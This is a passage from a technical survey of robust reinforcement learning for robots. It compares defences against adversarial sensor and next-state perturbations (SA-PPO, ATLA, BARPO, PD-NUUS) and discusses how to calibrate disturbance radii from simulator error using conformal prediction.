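Here μ(s) is the policy's average action, and Σ is the covariance of the noise around it. The inner search cannot start at ŝ = s, because the gradient there is zero. SA-PPO therefore either adds noise to the gradient steps or uses a convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the penalty over the whole ball.

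Methods for next-state sets, such as the gradient regularizer of Kuang and colleagues, instead lower the value estimate where it is sensitive to the state. One penalty can reveal a problem where the other shows none. In the three-state example, only the smoothing penalty reveals a problem, because the policy changes sharply while the value is flat. When a controller drives a cart towards an edge with a constant force, only the value penalty reveals a problem, because the value varies with the state but the policy doesn't.

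The same difference matters when designing attacks. To find a harmful false reading ŝ, the adversary should minimise Q(s,π(ŝ)), the value of taking the action chosen for ŝ in the true state s. Zhang and colleagues point out that minimising V(ŝ) does not achieve this, since V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in ŝ. A next-state adversary should minimise V(ŝ), because it does move the agent to ŝ.

Small observation errors can also be less harmful than small next-state errors. If the policy already chooses the action with the highest Q, and that action is not at the motors' limits, then Q is flat around it. A small action error therefore lowers Q by an amount proportional to the square of the error, whereas the loss from a next-state error is usually proportional to the error itself. But a network with a large K turns small observation errors into large action errors, which removes this advantage.

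### Experiments with SA-PPO and learned adversaries

The clearest result from 2020 is on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 state coordinates. The attacks could shift each normalised coordinate by up to 0.075. Without an attack, ordinary PPO earned 5,271 and SA-PPO earned 6,624. Under the strongest attack, PPO earned 884 and SA-PPO earned 6,074. Training PPO on attacked observations did not work. An agent attacked in half of its training steps earned only 234, even when tested without an attack.

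SA-PPO did less well on the other robots. Attacks cut its return from 3,523 to 1,403 on Hopper and from 4,912 to 2,468 on Walker2d, although both attacked scores were far above PPO's. The Hopper attacks used a radius of 0.075, which is 15 times the 0.005 that Kuang and colleagues chose for next-state disturbances on the same robot. Both radii are in normalised coordinates.

These scores depend on how well the attack searches. Because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, the 2021 paper trained a neural network to attack using PPO. The attacker must be able to run the policy repeatedly but doesn't need access to its gradients. On HalfCheetah, with a radius of 0.15, the best earlier attack reduced PPO's return from 7,117 to 489. The learned adversary reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards. It also lowered SA-PPO's return on Walker2d to 2,908, while no earlier attack in the comparison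 had brought it below 3,668.

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents and learned adversaries in alternation, a method they call ATLA. It resembles RARL, except that its adversary changes the readings instead of pushing the robot. The best version combined three things: a learned adversary, a recurrent network that remembers past readings, and the smoothing penalty. The HalfCheetah results were:

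| Method | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 | −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory or smoothing | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did not protect the agent, as PPO with a recurrent network scored −886 under attack. Smoothing alone was also insufficient on Hopper, where increasing the penalty never brought SA-PPO's return under attack up to ATLA's, and the largest penalty reduced its return without an attack to 1,436.

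An adversary that forces a different action at every step may be weaker than one that plans ahead. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) give a grid example in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The good route and the worst route begin with the same move, so an adversary that changes that move keeps the agent off the worst route. Their attack first learns a policy that earns as little reward as possible, then chooses false observations that make the victim imitate it.

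A policy that survives every attack in a test may still fail under a different one. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) pass the whole ball of possible readings through the policy network and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. They then calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach, which gives a guaranteed minimum return. On small tasks such as balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor, the guarantee held for observation errors up to nine times larger than with other training methods. Agents trained on individual attacks withstood those attacks better than ordinary agents did, but their guarantees were no better.

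Wendl and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to the modelled system and may fail if the real one behaves differently. Existing tools also cannot verify robots as complex as those in MuJoCo.

### Does robustness have to cost performance?

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which an agent can be robust without giving up return. If B(s) contains only false states with the same best action as s, an optimal robust policy exists, and it is also optimal without an adversary. The three-state example, which suggests that an agent may have to give up some return for robustness, does not meet this condition because S1 and S2 have different best actions.

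The condition is plausible for games with a few discrete actions, but taken literally, it rules out most continuous control. In the system x′ = x + u, the action that brings x to zero is different at every x, so the only permitted observation is the true one.

Li and colleagues nevertheless tested the idea on four MuJoCo robots. They compared standard PPO with training against the strongest adversary they could find, and with their own method, BARPO. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six attacks:

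| Task | Standard PPO | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training made the policies much more robust but reduced their return without an attack by 32 to 72 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the learning process. A strong adversary sharply lowers the scores of fragile policies, including those that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a better one, so gradient steps get stuck at the mediocre policy. In a toy problem with two states, this happened from about a third of starting policies.

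BARPO combines ordinary training with a weaker adversary, which looks for the reading that changes the policy's action distribution the most. It recovered most or all of the lost return, and its lowest return under attack was higher than that of worst-case training on every robot. Its policies still lost a larger share of their return when attacked. On Ant, for example, they lost 44 per cent, compared with less than 4 per cent for worst-case training. At least on these tasks, then, the training method caused much of the apparent loss of return from robustness. The results do not rule out some unavoidable loss, because nobody knows the best possible robust return on these robots.

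### Observation-robust policies under changed dynamics

The Lipschitz argument leaves open whether training against false readings helps when the robot's mass or friction changes. Smoothing could help by preventing violent reactions in unfamiliar states, but a smoother policy also has a lower gain and may correct real displacements too slowly.

There is little direct evidence on whether training against observation attacks makes an agent robust to changed dynamics. According to both papers by Zhang and colleagues, two early studies, by Mandlekar and colleagues (2017) and Pattanaik and colleagues (2018), trained on attacked observations but tested mainly under changed environment parameters. Zhang and colleagues also found that the attack in the second study followed the gradient of Q(ŝ,π(ŝ)) instead of Q(s,π(ŝ)). It therefore searched for a bad state to be in, as a next-state adversary does,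 and then showed that state to the agent as a false observation. Any robustness to changed dynamics in that study is weak evidence about training against correctly designed observation attacks.

Ying and colleagues tested CPPO against both false readings and displaced states. CPPO limits how bad the worst fraction of training runs may be, without simulating either disturbance. On MuJoCo tasks, it withstood both better than standard algorithms and earlier methods of the same type. The result shows that one policy can resist both disturbances, but not that training against one protects against the other. Zhang and colleagues expected their smoothing penalty to help real robots as well, but their experiments attacked only the observations.

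## Choosing the norm and the radius

Next-state sets and observation sets both require the designer to choose a norm and a radius. The norm determines which combinations of errors the adversary may use, and the radius determines their size.

### What the norm assumes

The infinity norm limits each coordinate separately, so every coordinate can be off by the full ε at once. Hopper's state has 11 coordinates, so the allowed errors form an 11-dimensional box whose corners lie √11·ε, or about 3.3ε, from the centre. An L2 ball of radius ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole error instead. If all 11 coordinates are off by the same amount, each can be off by only about 0.3ε. The ball touches every face of the box but fills less than a thousandth of its volume.

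Kuang and colleagues chose the infinity norm because it treats the disturbances in different coordinates as independent and gives their regularizer a simple formula. In the earlier example with slopes of 200, −80 and 20 and ε = 0.005, the worst point in the infinity-norm box lowers the value by 1.5. The worst point in the L2 ball of the same radius, which lies in the direction opposite the gradient, lowers the value by 1.08. If n coordinates affect the value equally, the worst point in the box lowers it √n times as much as the worst point in the ball.

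A box suits errors with unrelated causes. But a single fault often shifts several coordinates in a fixed pattern. For example, a cart that is heavier than modeled falls short of both its predicted position and its predicted velocity. The box contains that pattern along with every other combination of signs, including physically impossible ones.

When the state mixes units, the disturbance that ε allows also depends on the choice of units. With position in metres, velocity in metres per second and ε = 0.02, the adversary can move the cart by 2 cm. If position is in centimetres instead, the same ε allows only 0.02 cm.

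The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training data, so that ε is measured in standard deviations. However, a coordinate's spread may have little to do with the simulator's error in it. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent error in the cart's mass shifted its velocity by nine times SC-SAC's radius of 0.005, so the normalised box was too narrow in velocity. If the cart's position has a standard deviation of 2 m, the same box allows a position shift of 0.01 m, which is too wide because the wrong mass shifts the position by only 0.0011 m, about a ninth as much.

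### Boxes fitted to a policy's sensitivity

*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) gives each coordinate its own width, which varies from state to state. Its method, PD-NUUS, tests trained policies against false observations.

An experiment on Hopper shows why one width for every coordinate is not enough. A constant error was added to one coordinate of the observation at a time. Without errors, a PPO policy earned a return of 3,548. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle made no difference, but the same error in its angular velocity cut the return to 415. For errors from 0.1 to 0.3, the most sensitive coordinate was the torso's height.

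The designer chooses a tolerance β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return. PD-NUUS then searches for the widest boxes that keep the loss within β. The exact loss depends on the states the policy visits under attack, which are unknown in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore average over the states the policy visits without an attack, and add a penalty with weight α for attacks that strongly change the policy's actions.

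For small errors, they bound the penalised loss at state s by

Σᵢ ( |gᵢ|·rᵢ + ½·Mᵢ·rᵢ² ),

where rᵢ is the width allowed in coordinate i in either direction, gᵢ measures the first-order effect of an error there, and Mᵢ bounds the second-order effect. The average of this sum may be at most (1 − γ)β, because a loss of x at every step adds up to x/(1 − γ). The widths with the largest average sum are

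rᵢ(s) = ( κ − |gᵢ(s)| ) / Mᵢ(s),

provided they all lie between zero and a preset maximum. The constant κ is the same for all states and coordinates, and its value makes the average loss use the whole budget. Each coordinate widens until a little more width would cost the same everywhere.

Suppose a single state has two coordinates, g is zero, and M is 50 for the first coordinate and 12.5 for the second. With γ = 0.99 and β = 20, the budget is 0.2 per step and κ = 2. The widths are then 0.04 and 0.16, so the disturbance can be four times as large in the less sensitive coordinate.

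When g is zero, κ grows with the square root of β. The values for PPO on Hopper follow this rule closely, rising from 0.458 at β = 5 to 1.279 at β = 40. This agrees with the earlier point that a small action error has almost no first-order effect on a well-trained policy's performance.

The sets are easier to interpret than a fixed ball because β is in units of return, and because the widths show an engineer which sensor errors the policy tolerates in a given state. The same ε can mean very different things for different policies. The table gives the largest loss of discounted return on HalfCheetah under four attacks. (WocaR-PPO, like SA-PPO and ATLA, trains policies to withstand false observations.)

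| Policy | Return without attack | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Loss at β = 20 | Loss at β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 253.5 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| ATLA | 345.7 | 102.0 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 8.8 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

Across three robots, four training algorithms and four values of β, the loss stayed within β in 77 per cent of the 48 settings and within 1.25β in 85 per cent. This measure counts only losses that are too large, so boxes of zero width would pass every test. In the worst failures, at β = 40, SA-PPO on Walker2d and ATLA on Hopper each lost 128, more than three times β.

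The results also depend heavily on α, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each robot and algorithm. For WocaR-PPO on Hopper at β = 40, raising α from 0.15 to 0.2 reduced the loss under the strongest attack from 189 to 22. Their theoretical limit on the excess over β is too loose to help much. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.15 and advantages (differences between an action's value and the policy's average) of up to 1, it allows an excess of more than three million.

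Discounting also hides late failures. On Hopper at β = 40, one attack reduced SA-PPO's discounted return by 12 per cent but its total reward by 63 per cent, from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using the average return instead.

### From observations to next states

Next-state sets can also use a separate width for each coordinate and state, and a tolerance in units of return. The construction remains rectangular.

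The loss formula does not carry over. PD-NUUS calculates how a false reading changes the action, whereas a next-state disturbance changes the state directly. If the nominal model predicts s̃ and the adversary moves the system to s′, the total loss is

γ/(1 − γ) · E[ V(s̃) − V(s′) ],

averaged over the states that the disturbed system visits. The first-order effect now depends on the slope of V, which is rarely near zero. The penalty on changed actions also loses its purpose, because the disturbance can take the system to new states without changing the policy's action in any given state.

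The widths of the box should maximise the sum of their logarithms. If the value is roughly linear across the box, this makes each width inversely proportional to the magnitude of the slope in that coordinate. With slopes of 200, −80 and 20 and a permitted drop in value of 1.5, the widths are 0.0025, 0.00625 and 0.025. Maximising the sum of the widths instead would give as much room as possible to the coordinate with the flattest slope.

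These widths describe how much error a policy can tolerate, which may differ greatly from the simulator's error. A robot about to fall tolerates very little, so its box shrinks just when hard-to-model contact forces may cause the largest errors. Training against such a box would leave out the disturbances that matter most, though Chen and colleagues did not use their sets for training. The adversarial ellipsoid of Zhang, Wang and Boedecker instead extends furthest where the value is most sensitive.

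### Measuring the simulator's error

To measure the error, the designer runs the real system, records its transitions and calculates

e = ‖s′ − f(s,a)‖

for each of them. A high quantile of these errors can serve as the radius.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, set the radius from experiments with small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. Their nominal model predicts a robot's position and heading from its commanded speed and turning rate. They sent the robots to random positions, gave them random commands, and compared each state with the prediction made 0.033 s earlier. They used the largest of the 600 errors, 0.198, as the radius of a ball around the predicted next state.

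With 95 per cent confidence, this radius covers at least 99.5 per cent of errors from the same distribution. It would cover less only if all 600 samples had missed the largest 0.5 per cent of errors, which has a probability of 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A sample of 2,400 errors was consistent with this coverage.

The ball mixes units, which is a problem because the same radius, 0.198, limits position error in metres and heading error in radians. The robots' top speed is 0.2 m/s, so they travel at most 0.0066 m in one step, yet the ball allows a position error 30 times as large. The largest errors were probably in the heading, where 0.198 radians is about 11 degrees.

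Akella and colleagues tested controllers in simulation with disturbances drawn at random from the ball, then ran the best controllers on hardware. Those controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on a four-legged robot. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. Random disturbances are also a milder test than worst-case ones.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error bounds on any model, can set the radius below the largest recorded error. For N recorded errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the radius is the error with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 600 errors and a target of 99 per cent, the radius is the sixth largest error. The method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It needs at least 99 errors to give a finite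 radius at this level.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) points out that the guaranteed probability is an average over both the recorded data and the new error. The radius computed from a particular data set can therefore cover a new error with lower probability than the guarantee. With 99 recorded errors, about one data set in 20 gives a radius that covers less than 97 per cent of new errors.

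The radius can vary with the state and action. Nath and colleagues train a network to predict the covariance of the errors at each state and action. The covariance determines the shape of the ellipsoidal error set, and conformal prediction sets only its scale. Units cancel because each error is measured relative to its usual size, and the ellipsoid can account for correlated errors. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the average error in each coordinate by a function of the state and input. The resulting boxes have the same form as those of Chen and colleagues, but their size depends on the model's error rather than the policy's sensitivity.

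All these estimates hold only for states and actions like the recorded ones. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that the quantile may no longer describe future errors if conditions change after calibration. Robust training makes such a change likely because the new policy visits new states. The designer can record more data with the new policy, but training with a radius estimated from that data leads to yet another policy. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) uses weighted conformal prediction to extend the error bound to unfamiliar states, assuming that nearby states and actions have similar errors.

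### Coverage over a whole run

If the sets cover 99 per cent of steps and errors are independent, the probability that they cover every step of a 100-step run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Real errors are often dependent, which can raise or lower this probability. It is 99 per cent if one robot in a hundred has a fault that puts every step outside its set and the others have no such errors, and zero if every run has exactly one step outside its set. A step outside its set does not necessarily make the robot fail, but the worst-case guarantee no longer applies to that run.

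*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a simple correction, the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of a miss at each step. Covering a 100-step run with 99 per cent probability then requires a miss probability of at most 0.0001 at each step. A conformal radius at that level needs at least 9,999 recorded errors.

Seo and Bajcsy calibrate on whole runs instead. They take the largest one-step error in each run and then a high quantile of these maxima. The resulting bound covers all steps of a new run together, regardless of how the errors within a run depend on each other. If the runs are exchangeable, 99 of them are enough for 99 per cent coverage. Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 runs for their simulated car and measured errors by Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the procedure works equally well with a norm.

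*JEPA-Shield* (2026) also uses one maximum per run, but it compares complete predicted paths with real ones. Its error bound therefore includes errors that accumulate over several steps, so a designer could not use it directly as a one-step radius.

### Too small or too large

A radius that is too small misses real errors, and one that is too large makes the policy timid. Seo and Bajcsy measured both effects by halving and doubling their calibrated radius. In the test where the disturbance shifted the car's position, the safety filter made these errors:

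| Radius | Safe states classed as unsafe | Unsafe states classed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Double | 73.3% | 0.7% |

Even a well-measured error set restricts what a controller can do. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), a controller based on a simple model of a wheeled robot broke its safety limits in a more detailed simulator. When the design allowed for the measured gap between the two, the region where the controller could guarantee safety shrank. The set can also be too large because it includes a few implausible transitions. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) gives the example of a drone that a gust of wind may push to a nearby state but not to an arbitrary one.

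Kuang et al. and Queeney et al. both judged the radius by how well the trained policies performed in altered simulators, rather than measuring it. Tuning has the advantage of accounting for the training algorithm's limits. SC-SAC learned poor policies at a radius less than a quarter of the cart's normalised velocity error, so setting ε to that measured error would probably give a worse policy than using the tuned value.

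But a tuned radius does not measure the errors of a particular robot, and tuning requires altered environments that resemble the real one. A designer with some recorded transitions could combine the two approaches by setting the set's relative widths along each coordinate from the measured errors and tuning only their common scale. The designer could also use the recorded errors to estimate what share of real transitions falls inside the tuned set.
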